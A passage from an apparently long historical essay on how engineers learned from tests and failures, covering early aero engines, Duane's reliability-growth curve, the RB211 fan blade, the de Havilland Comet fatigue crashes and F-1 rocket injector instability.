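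The cylinders failed first. During preliminary runs to compare spark plugs, one cylinder head burned through after 9 hours, another after 11½ and a third after 12. The engineers replaced all nine cylinders and put the spark plugs aside. They also raised the proportion of benzol in the fuel to 60 per cent. Benzol, a product of coal tar, makes petrol less likely to knock, which is the uncontrolled explosion of fuel in the cylinder.

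They then began a 50-hour run, most of it at 90 per cent of full power. Every half-hour they shut the throttle quickly and opened it again to put a sudden load on the rod. After 33 hours and 16 minutes the thrust bearing failed. When the engineers took the engine apart, they found that nearly all its ball and roller bearings had begun to drag. They suspected dirty oil, because they had not changed it during the run.

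For the second attempt, the engineers fitted new bearings throughout and changed the oil after 15½ hours. They also did without the extra cooling air that another engine had supplied for the first ten hours of the earlier run. The J-4A completed its 50 hours with its bearings in good condition, but one piston head had cracked and 15 of the 18 valves leaked. The engineers reground the valves and ran the engine for almost 114 more hours on a dynamometer, a machine that measures an engine's power, at up to 2,000 revolutions a minute, above the rated 1,800.

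The repair worked, but the engineers had changed the bearings and the oil together, so they could not tell from the second run which change had helped. In the dynamometer runs, the oil stayed in the engine throughout and the bearings still turned freely, so dirty oil was an unlikely cause of the drag. The Navy's report suggested that the failing thrust bearing had damaged the others, but the thrust bearing did not fail again, so nobody could check. The connecting rod ran for more than 231 hours without noticeable wear, and the laboratory judged it suitable for general use.

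Wright's designers had saved weight on the J-4A by giving its cylinders fewer, more widely spaced cooling fins. The next version, the J-4B, had far more fin area. For the J-5, the engineer Sam Heron designed a completely new cylinder. He set the two valves at an angle of 70 degrees instead of 17, which made room for fins and airflow around the hot exhaust valve, and he partly filled the valve's hollow stem with a salt mixture that carried heat away. In 1927 Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic with a J-5 in about 33½ hours, almost exactly as long as the J-4A had run when its bearing failed.

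### What 150 hours can prove

By the mid-1930s, the Army required a new engine to pass a 50-hour development test before it could attempt the official type test, which lasted 150 hours by 1939. The Army and the engine makers expected parts to break. McCutcheon records that Continental bought extra parts before its 50-hour test to shorten repairs, and that Lycoming built three sets of parts. For the Wright R-3350, the Army bought one engine to test and planned to buy seven more once Wright knew what to change. Official testing continued with turbine engines. *Measuring Technological Change* (Alexander and Nelson, 1972) reports that every American production turbine engine of the previous 30 years had to pass a Model Qualification Test.

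Statistically, 150 hours is a short record. By the rule of three, even a test with no failures is compatible with an average of one failure every 50 hours. The evidence is stronger in practice, because an hour near full power wears many parts more than an hour of cruising and because inspectors can see wear that has not yet caused a failure. But the test provides little evidence about faults that develop only after thousands of hours or engine starts, or about engines that differ from the one tested.

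Test results also depend on the power at which the engine runs. Opie Chenoweth, a civilian engineer with the Air Corps, complained in June 1939 that American engines could not both deliver the short bursts of power that fighters needed and pass the 150-hour test at that rating. He proposed testing them for 150 hours at a lower rating and adding a separate 50-hour test for combat use, including five hours at high power in five-minute bursts. In an emergency, pilots would use the higher rating and mechanics would overhaul the engines every 50 to 100 hours instead of every 300 to 500. The proposal gave up some engine life for speed, a tradeoff that a test with a single pass mark could not measure.

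By 1980 engineers had found ways to learn more from each hour of testing. AGARD's *Turbine Engine Testing* (1981), the proceedings of a NATO research group's symposium in Turin, describes accelerated mission tests, which copy the changes of power in a typical flight and leave out the long, easy stretches between them. These tests suit low-cycle fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated starts and stops. This was one of the two main ways that parts wore out, along with the slow rupture of metal under stress. But a single test reproduces realistic conditions for only some of the engine's parts, and engineers need experience from service to know which.

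E. C. Simpson, who wrote the symposium's evaluation, saw another problem in the official test, which decided whether a manufacturer could sell its engine. He thought manufacturers were strongly tempted to "aim at this test, fix bayonets and charge" without doing enough of the testing that helps engineers design an engine or find its faults. An engine prepared this way may pass, but its makers will know much less about why it passed.

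### Two cheap jets

Frank Whittle, a young officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, and Hans von Ohain, a student at Göttingen in Germany, independently designed turbojets, which have no pistons. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves at high speed and pushes the aircraft forward. When Whittle took his idea to the Air Ministry in 1929, the ministry's expert, A. A. Griffith, judged it impractical. Griffith was himself working on a turbine to drive a propeller. The RAND study *Innovation and Military Requirements* (Perry, 1967) considers his judgement fair in many respects, since no available metal seemed able to withstand the heat and stress, but adds that checking Whittle's theory need not have cost much.

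American experts were also discouraging. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* describes how engineers at Pratt & Whitney and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined a jet proposal from an employee of the aircraft maker Douglas. They agreed that it would not work and that it would have no use even if it did.

Whittle found private investors, who formed the company Power Jets in March 1936. The Air Ministry let him work there for six hours a week but refused the company a research grant that October. Whittle could not afford separate tests of the compressor and turbine, and no suitable equipment was available anyway, so Power Jets ordered a complete engine. It first ran in April 1937, by which time the company had spent about $30,000. The engine produced less power than Whittle had expected, but the ministry now promised him $25,000 if he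 rebuilt it and ran it at a higher output for at least 20 hours.

Von Ohain had a richer backer in Ernst Heinkel, an aircraft manufacturer who had never built an engine. Heinkel wanted aircraft that were faster than German piston engines could make them. Von Ohain had only two or three assistants and some reluctant help from Heinkel's engineers. Perry dates the first run of von Ohain's engine to March 1937, a couple of weeks before Whittle's. An improved version flew in the Heinkel He 178 in August 1939, nearly two years before a Whittle engine flew.

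Perry estimates that each man completed his first demonstrations for no more than $75,000 in 1940 dollars. He contrasts them with an American company that spent $25,000 on a design study and then sought about $1 million from the government. He names the company as Northrop in the chapter on engines but as Lockheed in the conclusion. The $1 million is also not quite comparable with the $75,000, because in the chapter it is Northrop's estimate for developing a turbine to drive a propeller, whereas the $75,000 covers only early demonstrations. It is fairer to compare the $1 million with the $250,000 that Whittle expected to need for an engine fit to fly, which makes the American project about four times as expensive.

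The difference in method is easier to establish. The Army's first contract with Northrop required the company to design an engine but build only its compressor. The Army did not accept until 1943 that it needed a complete engine to test the compressor in, and that engine did not run until December 1944. Lockheed's engine was very complicated because it was designed for an aircraft that was to fly at 625 miles an hour at 50,000 feet, and Lockheed would not fund the development alone. Whittle and von Ohain started with simpler engines to find out whether they would run at all.

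Perry's other case, the aircraft wing that swings backwards in flight, shows how an expensive trial can mislead. The US military spent at least $10 million on two aircraft with such wings, the X-5 and the XF10F. Both had serious faults in the air, and people wrongly blamed the moving wing for several of them. A whole aircraft can fail for dozens of reasons, so it was a poor test of one part. Interest in the wing then lapsed for years, broadly as the hot stove effect predicts. Researchers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia later found a better wing arrangement in wind-tunnel tests that apparently cost less than $1 million.

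Perry concluded that a government should pay for the quickest and cheapest convincing demonstration of an invention before deciding what it wants the invention to do. His two cases support this, but he chose them because both inventions eventually succeeded. He also mentions R. E. Lasley, an American who assembled and ran a turbojet in 1934. The engine was very inefficient, and nothing came of it.

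### From a running engine to a squadron

Britain's first jet fighters reached their squadron in July 1944, more than seven years after Whittle's first run. Part of the delay came from his decision to build a whole engine first, which had made his demonstration cheap. His second engine failed after less than five hours. By the time the third began running in October 1938, the main problem was clearly burning the fuel properly. Whittle had no other way to supply enough air, so he had to test each new combustion chamber inside a complete engine. He got a satisfactory burner only in October 1940, from an engineer at an oil company. A month later the government lent Power Jets a large blower, which let it test the chambers separately. Perry nevertheless thinks Whittle was right to build a whole engine first, because the running engine brought in the money.

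The turbine blades took longer. Whittle made his first ones of stainless steel, and they often failed, according to an essay by the engineering writer Brian Potter, reprinted in part in Isegoria's *Why it's so hard to build a jet engine* (2025). Production engines needed a nickel alloy. When the Rover car company built a later Whittle design, the flow through the compressor became violently unstable and the blades wore out within 25 hours. They lasted longer only after GE supplied its own blades in July 1942. A Rolls-Royce version passed a 100-hour test in April 1943. But Whittle had been right about how long it would take to get an engine into the air. In 1935 he had allowed five to seven years, and it flew in May 1941.

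Germany accepted more risk than Britain. Its air ministry froze the design of the Junkers 004 engine early in 1944 and put it into production knowing it had defects. The engine was less durable than the British one, partly because Germany lacked the metals for heat-resistant alloys. But it powered the Messerschmitt Me 262, which was about 110 miles an hour faster than the first British jets. Germany needed fast fighters to stop Allied bombers, whereas Britain could wait for an engine that lasted. Each side's caution roughly suited its military position, though German pilots bore the risk of their government's choice.

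After the war, pilots still discovered many faults in engines that had already been through their official tests. Potter cites a US Air Force report that named engine failure as the leading cause of major accidents in US Air Force jets. In 1951, 149 such failures destroyed 95 aircraft and killed 25 pilots.

A much later engine failed to make the same move from test stand to aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *The Little Engine That Couldn't* follows the FJX-2, a tiny turbofan that Williams International built in a $100 million programme with NASA. A turbofan is a jet engine that also drives a large fan at the front. Four FJX-2s ran for more than 500 hours on the stand, with almost 900 starts, and soon reached the predicted thrust. Williams then persuaded NASA to skip the planned test flights so the company could start on a commercial version, the EJ22.

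The first EJ22 arrived at Eclipse, a new aircraft company, in the summer of 2002 and would not start. Over the next few weeks, starters overheated, seals leaked and fan blades broke. Eclipse sent engines back to Williams 15 or 20 times in 90 days. On the only flight, the engines could produce barely half their rated thrust without overheating. Williams denied breaking its contract and implied that the aircraft had grown too heavy, but excess weight does not explain a broken fan blade. The 500 hours had shown that the FJX-2 could work, but they were much weaker evidence that the EJ22 would keep working inside an aircraft. Scherer had pointed out this gap between early and late learning to Klein.

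### Duane's curve

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, proposed a formula for how fast testing closes that gap. He plotted the failure records of several kinds of machinery on logarithmic scales and found that they fell roughly on straight lines. If N is the number of failures in T hours of testing, his model is

N / T = K × T⁻ᵅ.

The left side is the cumulative failure rate, the average since testing began. K is a constant for the particular machine, and α measures how fast the rate falls. α should be about zero if engineers repair each failure without changing the design, and is positive if they find the causes and remove them. The inverse of the failure rate, T / N, is the cumulative mean time between failures, which grows in proportion to Tᵅ.

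The current failure rate is lower than the cumulative rate, because the cumulative rate still includes the failures of the early, worse design. Multiplying the cumulative rate, N/T = K × T⁻ᵅ, by T gives the total number of failures, N = K × T¹⁻ᵅ. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve, (1 − α) × K × T⁻ᵅ. The current mean time between failures is therefore the cumulative one divided by 1 − α.

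Suppose α is 0.4 and an engine has failed 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of testing, a cumulative mean of 50 hours between failures. After 10,000 hours, the cumulative mean will be 50 × 10⁰·⁴, or about 126 hours, and the current mean 126 / 0.6, or about 209. Doubling either mean again would take about 57,000 hours of testing in total, so further gains in reliability become increasingly expensive.

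| Test hours | Failures so far | Cumulative mean time between failures (hours) | Current mean time between failures (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 126 | 209 |
| 100,000 | 317 | 315 | 526 |
| 499,000 | 831 | 600 | 1,000 |

Each doubling of the current mean time between failures takes about 5.7 times as many total test hours. The common faults appear early, and once engineers have removed them, the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to appear. Even after half a million hours of testing, this engine would still fail once every 1,000 hours, far too often for an airliner crossing an ocean on two engines.

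The straight line describes a team that keeps finding and removing the causes of failure at a steady pace under steady conditions. No law of physics guarantees it, and it breaks down when the team introduces a new part, changes the test or runs out of faults it knows how to fix. The model is also unreliable far beyond the data, because its formula lets the failure rate fall towards zero for ever. It counts every failure equally, so a hundred leaking seals can hide one burst turbine disc.

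The J-4A's burned cylinders show how test conditions can make an unchanged design look better. Three cylinders burned in the first 12 hours, or one every 4 hours. Seven more burned in the 113 hours on the dynamometer, or one every 16 hours. Nobody had changed the design, but plotted as a record of growth, these figures would suggest a much improved cylinder. The engine was running on fuel with up to 60 per cent benzol, and five of the seven were cylinders from the first 12 hours that the engineers had put back into use.

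A cumulative average can also hide a deterioration. Suppose a bad modification at 10,000 hours makes the engine in the table fail every 100 hours instead of every 209. After another 1,000 hours and ten more failures, the cumulative average will have dropped only from 126 hours to a little over 122. Engineers who watch only that figure could easily miss that the failure rate has roughly doubled.

### The RB211 and the chicken

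Rolls-Royce designed the RB211 turbofan in the late 1960s for Lockheed's wide-bodied TriStar airliner. It planned to make the fan blades from carbon fibre to save weight. By most accounts the blades did well in other tests but shattered in May 1970, when engineers fired a chicken into the fan to simulate a bird strike. The company went bankrupt in February 1971, and the British government nationalised its aircraft-engine business.

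The blade was only one cause of the bankruptcy. Rolls-Royce had been developing a titanium blade in case the carbon one failed, as Nelson's argument for parallel designs would recommend, and it switched to titanium, which added some weight and expense. But the first engines also produced less thrust than promised, and the design had three separate shafts, which no earlier airliner engine had used. Rolls-Royce had agreed a fixed price with Lockheed, and by the autumn of 1970 it expected each engine to cost more to build than Lockheed would pay, a loss that would have remained even if the carbon blade had passed every test. Potter puts the total cost of bringing the RB211 into service at $874 million, close to $7 billion in 2025 money, and attributes the bankruptcy to delays and overruns in general.

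The failed bird test probably did so much damage because of its timing. Firing a chicken at a fan costs little compared with designing an engine, and because the test took place on a stand, the failure hurt nobody. But by 1970 Rolls-Royce had signed a contract promising a price, a weight and a delivery date that partly depended on the result, which made the failure enormously expensive.

GE later succeeded with composite fan blades on its GE90 engine. GE's *The Jet Engine That Opened Up the Globe* describes hundreds of tests with simulated birds, rain, snow and hail, often on successive days, in which engineers changed the blade in response to what they learned. A team that tests this often can treat a shattered blade as a routine result. The engine received its American certificate in February 1995. The account is the manufacturer's own, and GE also benefited from two more decades of work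 on materials, so the number of tests can't fully explain the success.

### What a new engine costs now

Pratt & Whitney spent an estimated $10 billion, in roughly 2016 dollars, on its geared turbofan, according to the Isegoria extracts from Potter. Prices in the United States rose about seventeenfold between 1940 and 2016, so after adjusting for inflation, that is more than 7,000 times what Whittle or von Ohain spent on a first demonstration. Whittle had to show that a turbojet could run, whereas a modern airliner engine has to run for tens of thousands of hours before an overhaul, burning gas at nearly twice the melting temperature of its turbine parts.

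Potter's explanation is that airlines won't buy an engine that is no better than existing ones, so every new project has to go beyond what its builders already understand. They can't rely only on what they learned from earlier failures. Fehrm (2024), in *Bjorn's Corner*, a column on airliner engineering, says that the engine now dominates the time and risk of developing a new airliner.

Engineers can limit the cost by modifying an engine that already works. In *Military Jet Engine Acquisition*, Younossi, Arena and colleagues (2002) analysed records of American military turbofans and projected that a new design with advanced technology would cost significantly more and take longer than a derivative of an older one. Development time also depended strongly on how many hours the developers ran complete engines. But the study's equations had large errors, especially for derivatives, and the researchers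 recommend the equations only for rough estimates at the start of a project.

Alexander and Nelson compared ten families of engines and found that in nine of them, derivatives improved more slowly than new designs did, because the original hardware limited what engineers could add. However, the builders of a derivative can still use some of the evidence from the parent engine's years of running. It applies only to parts they haven't changed, and only while those parts work at the same temperatures and loads as before.

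## The de Havilland Comet: learning from crashes in service

Engine makers could learn from a broken bearing because it broke on a test stand. De Havilland also used tests to look for weaknesses in the cabin of its Comet, the first jet airliner to enter passenger service, and tested it more severely than any rule required. But one test suggested that the cabin would last far longer than it did. The Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952, and by April 1954 two had broken up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. The fullest account is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), by a judge, Lord Cohen, and three expert assessors.

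To make a jet airliner profitable, de Havilland needed a very light aircraft that cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air pressure inside the cabin was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than outside, which pushed outwards on every square foot of the cabin wall with a force of nearly 1,200 pounds. The cabin swelled slightly on each climb and shrank back on each descent, so every flight was one pressure cycle.

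Metal fatigue is the process by which metal that easily bears a steady load can break after bearing the same load again and again. A small crack starts where the stress is highest, often at a hole or a sharp corner, and grows with each cycle of loading until the remaining metal gives way. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles the part survives. Parts made to the same drawing also last for very different times, which engineers call scatter.

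### A test on stretched metal

British rules required a cabin to withstand a third more than its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice the working pressure. It wanted a large margin against a burst window or door, and also believed that a cabin undamaged by such a load would not fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical rules for British airliners, shared this belief.

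De Havilland built a 26-foot section of the front cabin, with typical windows. Its engineers loaded this section some 20 to 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and another 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure. They did not intend these as fatigue tests. Designers already tested wings for fatigue because of early failures in gusty air, but until about the middle of 1952 nobody had realised that cabins might need fatigue tests too.

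In June 1953 the Board proposed that cabins should withstand 15,000 cycles. De Havilland resumed testing its front section the next month, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights. The section survived about 16,000 more cycles, 18,000 in all, before a fatigue crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company wanted the cabin to last for 10,000 flights, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

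The earlier overloads had made the test section unrepresentative. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. The alloy's breaking stress was about 65,000, so there seemed to be room to double the pressure. Later measurements on another Comet indicated a stress of about 43,000 at the very edge of the skin. Doubling the pressure would raise that to 86,000, well above the breaking stress, but the test section had not broken, so De Havilland at first doubted the measurements.

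The section survived because aluminium alloy stretches before it breaks. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the corners stretched permanently, though too little for an inspector to see, and the skin around it took more of the load. When the pressure fell, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal, which was now slightly too big for its place. At the next ordinary pressurisation, the corners started out squeezed, so their peak stress was lower than in the airlines' Comets, which had never been loaded to twice the working pressure, and fatigue took longer to break them. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls this effect cold-working and identifies the reuse of the section as the significant misstep.

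The section also differed from a real cabin in that a stiff bulkhead closed its open end, fairly near the windows that mattered, and could have changed the stresses around them. Even a perfect copy would have been only one specimen, and the assessors thought that the lives of highly stressed parts vary by at least 9 to 1. If a section that lasted 18,000 cycles was a strong one, a weak one could have failed at 2,000, far short of the 10,000 flights that de Havilland wanted.

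### Elba and the return to service

On 10 January 1954 Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter from its last two letters, left Rome for London. About 20 minutes later its radio went silent in the middle of a message, and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Yoke Peter had made 1,290 pressurised flights. Two months earlier, after a door repair, its cabin had passed a pressure test at 11 pounds per square inch, a third above working pressure. Passing such a test proves that a cabin can bear the load that day, but gives little idea of how many more flights it can withstand.

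British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, suspended its Comet flights. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board then listed everything that might have destroyed the aircraft. They considered fire the most likely cause. Among many other changes, they had steel plates fitted around the turbines in case a blade broke loose, although no blade had ever failed in an engine of this type. They also worried about fatigue in the wings, because gusts load a wing far more often than pressure loads a cabin. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer did not suspect the cabin, because they thought the 18,000 cycles had shown it was sound. The misleading test delayed the discovery that the Comet had a fault, and then delayed the search for it.

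By early March nobody had found the cause. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, told the Minister that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested" and that his board saw no reason to keep the Comet out of service. The Air Safety Board, which advised the Minister, also recommended a return to normal flying. The two opinions were not fully independent, because Brabazon sat on both boards. Aircraft makers and airlines also held eight of the 18 seats on the Air Registration Board.

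Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, while most of Yoke Peter's cabin was still on the seabed. Sixteen days later Comet G-ALYY, or Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples on a flight for South African Airways, killing all 21 people aboard. It had made 900 pressurised flights and, less than eight weeks earlier, had passed its own pressure test at 11 pounds per square inch. BOAC again stopped flying Comets, and this time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

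Cohen blamed nobody for the decision to resume. He noted that no country routinely grounded every aircraft of a type after one unexplained accident, and that the engineers had dealt with everything the experts then considered dangerous. His account of the custom is fair, but it doesn't show that the engineers were cautious enough. They had removed many possible causes without evidence that any of them was the actual one, so they had little basis for judging how much risk remained.

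### Flights in a water tank

The two accidents looked alike, since both aircraft had been climbing out of Rome. The changes made after Elba seemed to rule out many other causes. Sir Arnold Hall directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April he decided to test a complete Comet cabin for fatigue, and he chose G-ALYU, or Yoke Uncle, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights.

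His staff had a steel tank built around the aircraft. It was 112 feet long and held 200,000 gallons of water, according to the script of Learning on Screen's newsreel *Testing the Comet* (1954). The engineers filled the cabin and the tank together so that the weight of the water inside did not strain the structure, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. A cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and probably destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. Water barely compresses, so it stores far less energy. The cabin would only split, and the engineers could repair it and test it again.

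For each simulated flight, the investigators pressurised the cabin once and bent the wings with hydraulic rams to imitate gusts. About every thousand flights they raised the pressure by a third, as in an airline's proving test. They did not imitate vibration or the loads of take-off and landing, so a cabin was likely to last longer in the tank than in the air.

The cabin failed after 1,830 simulated flights, or about 3,060 flights counting those it had made in service. A crack had spread from the corner of an escape-hatch window. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, dates the failure to 24 June, about three weeks after the test began. Yoke Uncle had averaged just under three hours a flight, so the tank had reproduced the cabin loads of some 5,200 flying hours. At the rate Yoke Peter had flown in service, that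 would have taken more than two and a half years. The result came about ten weeks after Hall's decision, almost exactly as long as the Comets had been out of service after Elba.

| Cabin | Highest pressure before or during the test or service (working pressure = 1) | Pressure cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 | about 18,000 |
| Yoke Uncle, in the tank | 1.33 | about 3,060 |
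| Yoke Peter, off Elba | 1.33 | 1,290 |
| Yoke Yoke, near Naples | 1.33 | 900 (cause inferred) |

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced. He thought that if 3,000 flights was a fair average life, two cabins were unlikely to both fail at about 1,000. Percy Walker, the head of structures at Farnborough, replied that the three lives differed by little more than 3 to 1, well within the normal scatter, and that a single test could not show whether Yoke Uncle was typical. Walker had the better argument, and the lost aircraft were also not a random sample, because the first cabins to fail in a fleet are likely to be among its weakest.

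The overloads may not explain the whole difference between the two tests. De Havilland's section lasted about six times as long as Yoke Uncle, and scatter in fatigue life alone could produce a ratio that large. But the section lasted 20 times as long as Yoke Yoke, which is harder to attribute to chance. Cohen called the overloads "at any rate a partial explanation".

### Proof from the seabed

The tank test showed that a Comet cabin could fail early from fatigue, but investigators still needed proof that Yoke Peter's had. They got it because Yoke Peter had fallen into fairly shallow water. The Royal Navy searched depths of about 400 to 600 feet with television cameras, the first use of television for such work, and had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft by the end of August. Yoke Yoke lay more than 3,000 feet down, where salvage was hopeless.

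The failure in the tank also led the searchers to look further towards Rome, because if the cabin had burst, pieces of it had probably fallen some miles short of the main wreckage. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two windows for radio aerials, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one. Paint on the wing showed that pieces of the cabin had hit it while the wing was still whole, so the cabin had failed first. All four engines had nearly identical damage to their turbine shafts. Engineers reproduced this damage by swinging a running engine like a pendulum, which confirmed that the wing had pitched over violently after the cabin burst.

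Cohen said only that the same cause was "at least possible" for the Naples accident. If both aircraft had fallen into deep water, the tank test would have led investigators to strongly suspect this cause in both accidents, but they could not have proved it for either.

The court heard evidence in public for 22 days, and witnesses could challenge the official explanation. Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who made wooden propellers, blamed the glue that joined the cabin's skin to its stiffeners. He thought the skin and stiffeners might differ in temperature by 60 or 70 degrees Celsius, which would strain the joint. Farnborough measured a difference of about 10 degrees in steady flight. Jablonsky objected that conditions might be harsher in a climb. Cohen agreed that this objection had some merit, but he rejected the theory because the same glue had worked well in other aircraft and the glue in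 the wreckage showed no weakness.

### What the designers could have known

Cohen also cleared de Havilland of negligence. The company had followed what experts then regarded as good practice, and its static tests exceeded the rules. This defence is convincing for the original design. Engineers had heard of fatigue. Aerossurance traces the first published article on it to 1837, and Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that counsel for the Crown opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, a novel by Nevil Shute in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. But knowing that metal can fatigue did not tell them that a cabin would crack after a thousand flights. Few engineers had seen fatigue at stresses as high as the cabin's, because hardly anyone designed parts to carry them.

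The defence is weaker for the 1953 test, which was meant to measure fatigue. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier overloads might lengthen the section's life. He relied on the size of the margin, since 16,000 cycles was 20 times what any Comet had flown. Cohen found this reasonable given what was known at the time. But in June 1953 the Air Registration Board had proposed cycling above working pressure to allow for scatter, and de Havilland ran its cycles at or barely above working pressure. The test had also ended with a crack at a window corner, which was the right place to worry about. Harper's margin had to cover both scatter and the effect of the overloads, and nobody had measured either for this cabin. Testing a fresh section would have taken some more metal and a few months' work, and it would have removed the uncertainty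 about the overloads.

The missing information put passengers and crews at risk. They could not have known that the cabin's safe life was uncertain, and they had no say in whether to pay for a better test. The Comets' record before the Elba crash did not point to fatigue either. One had broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing all 43 people aboard, but an Indian inquiry attributed that accident to a violent storm. The rule of three assumes a constant chance of failure, whereas a fatigue crack makes failure more likely with age, so thousands of safe flights in young aircraft provide very little evidence about the safety of old ones.

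### New rules and old cracks

The Air Registration Board now wanted at least two airframes of each new type, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. A British rule of July 1956, which the FAA quotes, required a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". The inquiry recommended wide use of strain gauges, which measure how much the metal stretches at particular points. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that a witness at the inquiry advised sacrificing one complete aircraft of every new design. This makes each test expensive, but nobody is aboard the aircraft being tested.

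De Havilland planned to thicken the Comet's skin and redesign its windows. According to Aerossurance, the company published its findings and discussed them with organisations in Britain and abroad, so competitors could learn from de Havilland's failure. The much-altered Comet 4 began the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, but the Boeing 707 followed 22 days later, and de Havilland had lost its lead.

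Boeing and other makers designed their jets to be fail-safe, with more than one path for the load and features to stop cracks from spreading. The Comet's designers had instead set a safe life for the structure, after which it would need repair or replacement. Modern rules combine the two approaches and require an aircraft to remain safe with certain kinds of damage until the next inspection. Even so, in 1988 an 18-foot length of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 because of fatigue and failed bonding that inspectors had missed.

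### Learning before the crash

The Comet inquiry was thorough but not completely independent. Hall, who led the technical investigation, had been a member of the Air Safety Board, which had recommended returning the Comet to service. Over the following decades, governments increasingly separated investigators from the people who regulate and run aviation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. International standards came to state that the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

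An investigation still begins only after an accident. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

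The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Its staff remove names from the reports before sharing them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

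A near miss provides evidence with almost no harm, if somebody notices it and is willing to report it. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs. They would probably have done little for the Comet, because its pilots had no sign that a crack was growing beside a window. Inspectors did find small cracks in Comets and, following normal practice, drilled a hole at each end to stop them from spreading. In Yoke Peter's wreckage, investigators found a crack that had grown past its hole. It had not caused the crash, and the factory had no record of approving the repair.

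## Rocket engines and the Space Shuttle: tests of parts, tests of the whole, and near misses

A large rocket engine runs for only a few minutes in flight, and before the Space Shuttle hardly any of the hardware came back for inspection, so rocket builders had to find most faults on the ground. They had to decide how much they could learn from testing separate parts, which are fairly cheap to break, and what faults would appear only in a full-size engine at full power.

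### The F-1 and its injector

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that sent astronauts to the Moon. Each produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust and burned about three tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. *Stages to Saturn*, a NASA history (Bilstein, 1980), quotes an early head of Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, calling the F-1 "a big dumb engine". Its propellants and general design were conventional, but nobody had built a rocket engine nearly as large.

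The injector, a metal disc about a metre across at the top of the combustion chamber, sprayed fuel through 3,700 holes and oxygen through 2,600. Such a spray never burns perfectly evenly. A patch that burns too fast raises the pressure around it and sends a wave through the chamber. The wave disturbs the spray, which can then burn in step with the wave and strengthen it. Engineers call this combustion instability. In the early F-1 injectors, the wave usually travelled round the chamber between 440 and 540 times a second, and with one design the pressure swings reached four times the chamber's average pressure. Waves like these burned the injector's face and could destroy the engine.

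Engineers understood this loop in outline but couldn't calculate whether a particular injector would start it. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, list the processes involved, including spray formation, droplet evaporation, turbulent mixing and the chemistry of burning. These processes affect one another and occur on very different scales of size and time. Thirty years after the F-1's troubles, full-scale tests were still designers' best source of information. Wernher von Braun, who directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, told headquarters in November 1962 that the industry had been forced into "almost a completely empirical approach". He complained that this approach was slow and expensive, and that engineers learned little from it because a cure for one engine usually didn't work on another.

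Between January 1959 and May 1960, Rocketdyne ran 44 full-scale tests for the F-1 with injectors based on those of a smaller engine, using cheap, rough, heavy hardware. Combustion became unstable in 20 of the tests without being deliberately disturbed. The next injectors followed the design of the H-1, another smaller engine, and were much less stable in the F-1 than in the H-1. Instability destroyed a complete F-1 on 28 June 1962, and Rocketdyne had lost two more by the end of January 1963. Brainerd Holmes, NASA's head of manned space flight, asked whether to start work on a backup. Engineers from Marshall and Rocketdyne persuaded him that a backup would take effort away from the F-1. Nelson had recommended parallel work where prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. A second giant engine would have been expensive, but injectors were cheap, and Rocketdyne tried many of them.

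Project First ran from October 1962 to September 1966 and accounted for about 2,000 of the 3,200 or so full-scale tests in the F-1's development. Its engineers tested 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 layouts of baffles, copper walls that stick out from the injector's face and divide it into compartments so that a wave cannot easily run across it. Oefelein and Yang list only about thirty combinations of the two. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, a history of American rocket engines, gives a figure of 210 injector designs, but that is just 14 times 15. Rocketdyne used 1,307 of the project's tests, about two-thirds, to improve a single combination.

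### Bombs in a running engine

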